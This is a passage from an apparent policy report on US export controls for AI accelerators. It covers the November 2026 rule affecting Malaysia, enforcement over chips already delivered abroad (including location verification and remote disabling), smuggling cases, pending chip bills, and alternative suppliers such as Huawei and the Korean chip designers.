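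G42's position depends on its staying on the approved list. BIS mentions no change to the list in its summary of the November rule, so the exemption presumably still works as it did in July. The exemption requires every end user to be approved, which should exclude Chinese tenants of any size. But BIS long held that a cloud customer doesn't receive an export, and a lawyer might argue that someone who rents a few GPUs isn't an "end user". Section 744.24 settles this question for large tenants.

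The Malaysian company needs a licence even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. It can keep using the chips it already has to serve those customers. Selling its old H100s to another company in Malaysia counts as a transfer and also needs a licence, unless the buyer is American. If it also rents more than 200 of its new GB300s to a Chinese company, BIS will have a second reason to examine the application.

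### Nvidia's halt in Southeast Asia

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), partners such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. The reported halt did not include Brazil, the fifth country on the new list.

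BIS had required a licence, not imposed a ban, and had exempted American buyers. If the halt covers them as well, Nvidia has gone further than the rule requires. It had reason to be careful, because American officials were investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed over possible diversion.

The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply. One executive complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). On 6 December the Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, still called the situation "quite worrying", according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He said that negotiations were continuing and that Malaysia was seeking a common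 position with Singapore and other neighbours.

### Objections from industry and partner governments

Malaysia accepts much of the rule. Two days after BIS released it, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centres should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His main complaint, which he made in parliament, is that Malaysian officials can't stop illegal re-exports when "we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names. BIS has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status, so it would find it hard to justify withholding the names.

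The economic objection is that the rule will hurt a legitimate industry. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), or 35 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Banks halted about $500 million in loans to the cloud company Aolani, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

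The rule did not cause all of the damage. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), published three days before BIS released the text, quoted bankers as saying that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had already stalled. Lenders were worried about the Megaspeed investigation and expected some kind of control. The former manager's explanation also supports BIS's case. The manager said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients. If that is typical, much of the boom depended on the gap that BIS wanted to close. Data centres with other customers should suffer less, and a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not fled.

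Prime Minister Anwar accepts that chips American companies produce in Malaysia may go only to the United States, but he refuses any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Neither condition appears in BIS's summary of the November rule, which concerns AI chips going into Malaysia and the tenants who use them, so Anwar may have been describing a wider trade negotiation. His statement leaves open how Malaysia would respond if BIS refused licences to data centres with Chinese tenants. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia had asked for clarification on providing data-centre services to third parties.

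Industry lawyers at Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's statements about earlier deployments with Chinese remote users "contestable". Operators who rented chips to Chinese companies before November could point to two BIS opinions that cloud computing was not an export. BIS replies that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. Although that is a good reason to change the rule, it does little to justify treating operators who followed the old opinions as if they had broken it.

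The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." As with the July rule for the UAE, the government took no public comment beforehand. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies consider commenting now on the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so BIS will have about four weeks to make any changes before existing operators with large Chinese customers must have a licence.

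## What Washington can do about chips already delivered

If BIS refused every new licence for Malaysia, the accelerators already in Johor would keep running. The US government claims authority over those chips for as long as they exist, but it has no police powers in Malaysia and, as far as outsiders know, no way to switch the chips off. Its practical power depends on who operates the chips, whether anyone broke export rules to get them there, and how soon they will need American parts or software.

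### Legal authority over a chip abroad

After a chip is delivered, US export rules still cover its resale and any restricted new use. If the chip was exported illegally, General Prohibition Ten also bars anyone who knows about the violation from buying, using, storing or servicing it, wherever it is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had, but only "until further notice", which implies that BIS believes it could order them to stop.

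The legal position differs from cluster to cluster. Jülich needed no licence for JUPITER's chips, so BIS would probably have to write a new rule before it could object to how Jülich uses them now. Humain's chips came with security and reporting conditions that BIS can already enforce. A company in Shenzhen that knowingly runs diverted chips is breaking US law, but US penalties may have little effect on it if its staff and money stay in China.

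| Means | In use in December 2026? | Speed | What the host government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions and inspections | Yes, for licensed chips | Weeks for a visit; about four months to punish a refusal | Keep the inspectors out |
| Orders to the operator, or penalties | Yes | Hours for a US operator; weeks or months for a foreign one | Take over the site and forbid compliance |
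| Refusal of parts and new chips | Yes | Deliveries stop within days; the cluster shrinks over years | Stockpile parts and reuse those from broken servers |
| Withdrawal of software and support | Possible; no known case against a sovereign cluster | Help stops at once; problems build up over months | Keep running the old versions |
| Location verification | Partly, through Nvidia | Minutes to raise a doubt; weeks to investigate it | Forbid the reports or disconnect the site |
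| Remote disabling | No known system | Minutes, if it existed | Refuse to buy chips that have it |

### Inspections and penalties

American officials can inspect a foreign data centre only if the host government lets them in. Under a policy from October 2022, BIS gives the government 60 days to allow a check. If the government doesn't, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it almost anything under US export controls. The data centre would keep running during those four months, and the eventual penalty mostly blocks future deliveries, which BIS could have threatened to do at the start.

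Nvidia also visits customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. A Carnegie Endowment researcher told Hancock that Nvidia would probably pay more attention to these checks in the Gulf after its recent troubles.

Penalties work best on an operator with something to lose in the United States. An American cloud company that defied BIS would risk heavy fines and prison for its executives. It would probably obey within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The host government could seize the building and order local staff to keep the machines running, but the staff would struggle without the administrator passwords.

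A foreign state company has less to fear from American courts, but BIS can put it on the Entity List. According to Stan, the November 2026 rule threatens such listings where countries tolerate evasion. Listing a national telecoms company would hurt it badly, since it probably buys American equipment for much more than AI. The listing would also start a diplomatic quarrel, so Washington is unlikely to impose one over a minor breach.

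### Parts and software

Refusing new chips is quick to start, as Nvidia's halt on whole servers in South-east Asia showed. Refusing spare parts would work the same way, because a replacement GPU is itself a controlled chip, but it would also affect machines already running.

A data centre can buy pumps, power supplies and cables from many countries besides the United States, but it can't easily find another source for Nvidia GPUs or the Nvidia switches that link the chips in a rack. The owner can repair servers with working parts from broken ones, which keeps most of the cluster running but makes it smaller.

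If Nvidia withdrew its software support, programs already on the machines would normally keep working. The owner would lose bug fixes, security updates and help from Nvidia's engineers, and new AI models might eventually need software that the old machines don't have. Subscription software could stop working sooner if it has to renew its licence online. The host government could change copyright law to let the owner keep using the programs, but it couldn't make Nvidia write new versions.

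### How long a cluster would stay useful

Meta published unusually detailed failure figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of training on about 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faults in the GPUs' memory interrupted it 72 times. As a yearly rate, that is:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent

Many of those GPUs probably worked again after a restart or repair, so 9 per cent is a pessimistic figure for permanent losses. The table shows the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, with no replacements, at that rate and in a milder case where a third of the faults are permanent.

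| Years without new chips | GPUs left if every fault is permanent | GPUs left if a third are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,100 | 9,700 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 9,100 |
| 5 | 6,200 | 8,600 |

Actual losses could be higher in later years, since old machines tend to fail more often and servers also break for reasons unrelated to their GPUs. Epoch AI's typical lifespan of three to six years is a useful check. If Washington cut off a cluster when its chips were two years old, the owner could expect one to four more years of normal service, and longer if it accepted declining capacity as hardware failed.

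The cluster would stay useful for national purposes throughout. Even with 6,200 H100s, it could repeat the training of SK Telecom's A.X K1 in 12 to 18 days. It would fall behind the frontier much sooner, because about 1,100 Rubins match the peak computing power of all 10,000 H100s and use roughly a quarter of the electricity. A government that wants to compete with OpenAI would therefore be hurt by a cut-off within a year or two, while a health ministry running a finished model might not notice for several years.

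### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends a question to the chip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, which proves that the right chip replied, and the server measures the round trip. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the server:

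maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore sends a request to a GPU that should be in Johor and receives the reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

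Delays from slow equipment or indirect cables only make the chip seem further away. If a response takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away by fibre, a range that includes both Johor and Hong Kong. A slow response may mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy. The method also needs servers near the chips, particularly close to a border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a response within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that a chip had crossed the border, even assuming that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre.

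*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds this method less precise than GPS but much harder to fool. IAPS thinks developers could add it cheaply with software alone. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen are more cautious in *Tracking AI Chips*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They judge signal checks backed by physical inspections to be the best option, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the limitations. They see the checks mainly as a source of leads for investigators, and recommend that an independent body run the servers to avoid relying on a chip company to report its own customers.

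A location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In the invented cluster, the national telecoms company could replace the American operator, and a Chinese tenant could replace the hospital group, without changing the signal times. Location checks are useful against smuggling, but they do little to help Washington keep control of a sovereign cluster that stays where it is.

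The disconnected systems that defence ministries buy can't respond to an outside server, so BIS would have to inspect them or trust the owner.

Customers can already prove the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits with Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia introduced in 2025. It uses server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 3 per cent of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Humain may well count as a neocloud, but a public research centre such as Jülich almost certainly doesn't.

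### Remote disabling

Engineers could design a chip that works only with a valid digital permit, which a company or government would renew every few weeks. If the permit expired, the chip would slow down or stop. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that mature methods can restrict where some chips work. No public evidence shows that anyone has put such a control into the AI accelerators now in foreign data centres.

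Buyers still worry that chips could be tracked or disabled remotely after delivery. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed tracking requirements. Nvidia replied publicly that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any.

A kill switch built into the chips would be Washington's fastest and most complete form of control, but it would also give foreign governments a good reason not to buy them. Criminals or a hostile state could do serious harm if they gained control of the switch, since American hospitals and banks use the same chips. A host government could do little after installing such chips, so it would have to refuse them at the time of purchase or insist on holding the keys to the switch itself.

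### How well enforcement works now

No one knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. In a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is about six times the number of chips in JUPITER, but the wide range makes it very uncertain.

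Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for smuggling that investigators found. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges in October over servers that allegedly went to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months.

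The largest recent case involves the Singapore company Megaspeed. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts it at $2.5 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, that would buy servers with roughly 50,000 to 70,000 H100s, at least twice as many chips as JUPITER has. This estimate is better treated as an upper limit, because prosecutors have not yet proved how many servers reached China.

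The case began in March 2026 with charges against people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. On 8 December, prosecutors published an expanded indictment that described Megaspeed's alleged role. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the defendants sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military. The new indictment names three individuals as defendants. An American is awaiting trial, while a Chinese citizen and a Taiwanese citizen remain at large. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Convictions might deter others but wouldn't recover any servers already in China.

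Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". In 2023 Fist and Grunewald counted one BIS export control officer for all of South-east Asia and Australia. A single officer can't regularly visit every data centre in Johor, let alone check the serial numbers inside. Tips from insiders may be the cheapest help BIS can get, and in May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports to the agency, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

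### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon require more checks. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate each released a version of the annual defence bill, with some differences unresolved, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House version includes three chip bills. They were not yet law on 9 December, when The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

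- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more power over chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).
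- **The MATCH Act** would tighten controls on the equipment that China needs to make chips.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure out of the defence bill. Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about diversion in the week of 30 November 2026. Nvidia now says it has "confidence in Congress" to set limits on exports to countries of concern. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

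Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that it would help honest buyers too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push countries towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which allow smuggling. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more of them. A country like Malaysia would benefit, provided BIS did approve more licences.

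The chip industry's main objection to the tracking requirements was practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is now much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated signal-delay checks on H100s.

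Security and trust are harder problems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the new features, including in allied countries. The risk depends on the design, and is lower for a program that only answers location queries than for one that can change how the chip runs. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign customers would still trust American technology. A government that buys a cluster for autonomy is unlikely to welcome even a harmless feature that reports to Washington, because a later software update could add other functions.

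Governments may be able to avoid the signals, because the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department accept on-site audits instead. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) also allowed companies headquartered in the United States to certify that they kept secure control of their chips. If that option survives, Amazon could certify its own chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian state company would need inspectors or signal checks.

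Others think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, when inspections need to be unannounced to be reliable, and that Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement. But Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, allows about a year to put even near-term methods into practice, so a much shorter deadline might not produce working checks any sooner.

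The March text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. If Congress passed it unchanged in December 2026, a GPU that reached Jülich or Johor before the requirement began, and stayed with the same owner, would probably need no security mechanism. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds could cover more of the chips already abroad, because operators can install software on running machines and Nvidia can make installation a condition of their next order.

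## Whether other suppliers can replace US accelerators

A government could buy accelerators from a company outside the United States instead of Nvidia, but no such company could fill a large foreign campus in December 2026. South Korean companies sell accelerators that run trained models well, and Huawei has begun offering its best chips to foreign customers. US law still applies to these chips because the factories that make them use American equipment. CNAS finds it "hard to envision" any sovereign compute project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology soon.

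The table uses the designers' own figures, including the specifications Huawei announced for the 950DT in 2025.

| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNGD | FuriosaAI, South Korea | TSMC | 0.5 | 0.26 | 48 GB |
| Rebel-Quad | Rebellions, South Korea | Samsung | 2.0 | 1.0 | 144 GB |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei, China | SMIC; TSMC for some earlier parts | about 1.6 | 0.8 | 128 GB |
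| Ascend 950DT | Huawei, China | Probably SMIC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 144 GB |
| GB300 | Nvidia, US | TSMC | 5.0 | 2.5 | 288 GB |
| Rubin | Nvidia, US | TSMC | 17.5 | 8.8 | 288 GB |

### South Korea's accelerators

Rebellions' Rebel-Quad is close to Nvidia's H200 in speed and memory. That puts it about two generations behind Rubin, but an H200-class chip is still useful to a ministry that wants to run a trained model. FuriosaAI's RNGD is much slower, and its main advantage is its power draw of about 180 watts, a quarter of an H100's rating. LG's AI laboratory adopted the RNGD in 2025 to run the company's EXAONE models.

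Production volumes are small. FuriosaAI said in January 2026 that it had received its first production batch of 4,000 cards, or about 1,000 H100e. The South Korean government bought 26 times as much computing power from Nvidia in its 2025 round alone.

Both companies support PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building models, so a customer can run many published models without writing code for the chip. Training a large model from scratch is harder, because the software has to coordinate thousands of chips for weeks. SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model on Nvidia H200s, even though CNAS lists Rebellions as the consortium's chip partner. The planned National AI Computing Center will be a better test of Korean chips, since its 15,000 chips are supposed to include some.

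### Japan, Europe and Canada

Japan's Preferred Networks designs the MN-Core 2, which has about 40 per cent of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The company uses the chip in its own machines and rents it out through its cloud service. The large Japanese programmes described earlier, at SoftBank, Sakura Internet and AIST, all run on Nvidia chips.

Europe is further behind. Jülich plans to add processors from the French company SiPearl to JUPITER, but these are general-purpose processors, so they can't replace its GPUs. Spain's Openchip, founded in 2024, plans an AI chip to rival Nvidia's, but Dale doubts that either SiPearl or Openchip will be more than a niche player. EuroHPC has also promised the Dutch company Axelera up to €61.6 million, about an eighth of JUPITER's budget, to develop a chip for running trained models. The EU's auditors called its strategy to make 20 per cent of the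 world's semiconductors by 2030 "deeply disconnected from reality".

Dale also names Graphcore of Britain and Tenstorrent of Canada as significant smaller designers, but considers them "risky bets" for national infrastructure. Buyers also can't count on such companies keeping their nationality. SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024, and Tenstorrent now has its headquarters in California.

### A Korean chip can still need a US licence

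The Rebel-Quad has a total processing performance of about 16,400 by BIS's formula, slightly more than an H100. Samsung makes it in a factory that uses American equipment, so it meets the conditions of the foreign direct product rule. If a Malaysian state company ordered it in December 2026, the seller would apparently need a BIS licence, just as Nvidia would, even though Korean companies design and make the chip.

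The US controls probably also cover FuriosaAI's slower chip, the RNGD. Its processing performance is about 4,100, below the main limit of 4,800, but a lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with a performance of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. The RNGD has 653 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it about 6.3.

Most designers of advanced chips also rely on software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens EDA, all of which are based in the US, though Siemens EDA is German-owned. Customers need digital keys to keep using the software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) clarified that a key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks, even if the key only renews a licence. In May 2025 the US government told the three companies to stop supplying China, then lifted the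 restriction in July during trade talks. A similar order against a Korean designer would delay its next chip, but the chips it had already sold would keep working.

A Korean buyer would still gain some independence, because it would rely on Rebellions rather than Nvidia for processors, updates and repairs. It would also no longer depend on Taiwan, because Samsung makes both the processor and the memory. To stop a sale within South Korea, Washington would have to impose a new licence requirement on an ally or put pressure on Samsung, which has a large factory in Texas. It could do so, but this would harm relations with South Korea much more than holding up a shipment from Nvidia would.

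### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend accelerators abroad without a confirmed sale, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and South-east Asia only a couple of thousand chips, and these were its second-best model because it couldn't make enough 910Cs.

In August 2026 it made a better offer to the Egyptian government. It would supply 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training and another 600 for running models, which would be either 950-series chips or the older 910B. It promised to finish in 12 months. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would provide about 1,000 H100e, equivalent to 400 GB300s. The US State Department tried to organise a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi's visit to Cairo.

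Egypt then announced its first large AI data centre, a 200-megawatt site valued at $1 billion that will use Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). At Epoch AI's prices, 200 megawatts of fully equipped capacity would cost $7.6 billion, so the $1 billion figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

Foreign customers can also rent Huawei's chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) gives 30 November as the start of commercial service. Amir (2026), in *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters*, describes Huawei as renting out clusters "across the world", but the chips may stay in China even if the customers are abroad. The first 950DT cluster for foreign customers, which cost about $150 million, is in a city on China's southern coast, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила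 первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). A government that rented it would send its data to China and own no hardware, so the arrangement would hardly count as sovereign compute.

Amir also reports that Jensen Huang compared the Ascend 950 to Nvidia's H200. The comparison is fair for memory size, but the 950DT has only about half the H200's peak 8-bit speed. It is also slower than Huawei's own 910C by this measure, although it has larger and faster memory.

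### Malaysia's two systems

Malaysia came closest to choosing Huawei. In September 2026 it was considering Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $490 million). Choosing it would have made Malaysia the first foreign government to openly prefer Chinese accelerators to American ones, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). The government had not signed a contract or announced how many chips it wanted.

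In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. BIS presumes that Huawei designed these chips with American software or had them made with American equipment, without the necessary licence. General Prohibition Ten, which bans knowingly using illegally exported goods, would then apply to a customer in Kuala Lumpur, for example. The 950 series came later, but the same reasoning would cover it.

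In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar and asked him to include American companies in the project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one with Chinese technology and one with American. According to ifeng's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), Rubio argued that Malaysia should give American companies a role in AI because it had given Huawei one in its 5G network. He proposed a group led by IBM that includes Nvidia and Amazon.

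Washington offered $50 million towards the American system. Spent entirely on hardware, that would buy about 600 to 770 GB300s at Epoch AI's prices, which is more computing power than Huawei offered Egypt. Malaysian officials had planned a single platform for all government data, including secrets, and now have to decide which data each system will hold.

The US government responded to the possible Huawei purchase with money and a competing offer, and there is no public sign that it threatened to prosecute anyone. This response suggests that General Prohibition Ten is a weak tool against a foreign government. It may work better on private companies, because a bank or data-centre owner that does business in the United States has more to lose. Malaysia also needs BIS licences for the Nvidia chips in its commercial data centres, which would have given Anwar a reason to accept the American system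 even if Rubio never mentioned them. Anwar says Malaysia is not leaning towards the United States or China, though he finds Beijing generally easier to deal with (The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026)).

### What each choice leaves in place

Huawei's supply chain is less American than Samsung's, but it still includes foreign parts. In 2025 the research company TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910C accelerators and found silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei probably relied on stockpiles, because the 2024 BIS rule put new controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. It has announced its own memory for the 950 series. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and its older chipmaking machines came from ASML and from American and Japanese suppliers.

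| Choice | Does the buyer avoid a US vendor? | Does the buyer avoid US law? | What the buyer depends on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions | Yes | No | Samsung, and US design software and equipment |
| FuriosaAI | Yes | No | TSMC, SK Hynix, and the same US software and equipment |
| Preferred Networks | Yes | No | TSMC, and the same US software and equipment |
| European AI chips | Yes, once they exist | No, if TSMC or Samsung makes them | Small companies with uncertain funding |
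| Huawei chips in the buyer's country | Yes | Not on BIS's reading, though enforcement is difficult | Huawei for updates, repairs and new chips |
| Huawei chips rented in China | Yes | Not on BIS's reading | Huawei and the Chinese government |

Huawei is the only supplier in the table that would probably keep delivering against Washington's wishes. Buying from Huawei would therefore protect against an American cut-off but expose the buyer to a Chinese one. Having two systems, as Malaysia would, spreads that risk but means running both. Neither system could readily replace the other if the other lost its supplier, because moving software between them would take work.

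### What US allies could withhold

The United States also depends on other countries for its chips, above all on TSMC in Taiwan, the South Korean memory companies and ASML in the Netherlands. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes almost all of the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and other companies produce most of the chemicals. If any of these governments stopped exports, Nvidia would soon have trouble making its newest chips.

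Japan has used this kind of power before. In 2019, during a political dispute, it tightened controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed. Korean factories kept running, but South Korea's government and companies began looking for other suppliers.

Using it against Washington would be much riskier. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of its 2024 revenue from North American customers, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. ASML could lose its American parts, which include a light source that its own subsidiary builds in San Diego. An export ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it, because their own buyers, such as SoftBank and the South Korean government, need new Nvidia chips.

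Allies have had more success in bargaining over the rules. In 2024 BIS claimed authority over some foreign chipmaking equipment, arguing that it contained chips nobody could make without American technology. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls on sales to China, but not those from South Korea. The exemption let the Japanese and Dutch governments make their own licensing decisions, as long as those stayed close enough to what Washington wanted. Both countries therefore have influence over US policy towards China, but this doesn't entitle them to GPU deliveries.

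### Whether US controls help Huawei

Critics of export controls argue that they create competitors, and China is their best example. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). US controls took many sales from Nvidia and gave Huawei customers who might otherwise never have tried its software. The controls may be having a similar effect elsewhere. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes foreign demand for Huawei's clusters to geopolitics and buyers' wish for more than one supplier. In June, Huawei's cloud chief for Latin America said that the company was considering Ascend deployments in the region (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Five months later, BIS made Nvidia chips harder for Brazilian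 companies to buy.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Malaysia was already leaning towards Huawei two months before the November rule, and the cluster for foreign customers opened shortly before the rule took effect. The rule can't have caused either, though fear of future controls could still have influenced both.

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to benefit from the demand. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. Output has probably grown since. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips per full supernode, 1,000 would hold 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e. Nvidia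 had shipped 3 million Blackwells, or roughly 6.8 million H100e, almost a year earlier. Huawei has other chips outside these supernodes, but it would need more than twenty times as many outside them as inside to match that figure.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will narrow the difference only slightly. It is due in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)). Under the plan Huawei published in 2025, the chip would match the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

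The two arguments are compatible, because controls on finished chips give buyers a reason to look elsewhere while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what other suppliers can offer. For now the equipment controls matter more outside China. Huawei could probably deliver 2,008 chips to Egypt, but matching the 35,000 GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 would take about 175,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is nearly as many AI chips as BIS expected Huawei to make in all of 2025.

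## Calculating the share of world accelerators beyond US reach

CNAS states in its index that 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. American operators run much of the other 10 per cent, and nearly all of it will have to be replaced with American chips when it wears out. The share beyond US reach therefore depends on whether the analyst defines control by location, operator or chip supply.

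### Where the 90 per cent comes from

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and two other institutions, draws on a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers compiled from company announcements, the TOP500 ranking and records of notable AI models. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. CNAS cites an Epoch AI web page with the same shares, so its figure is not an independent measurement.

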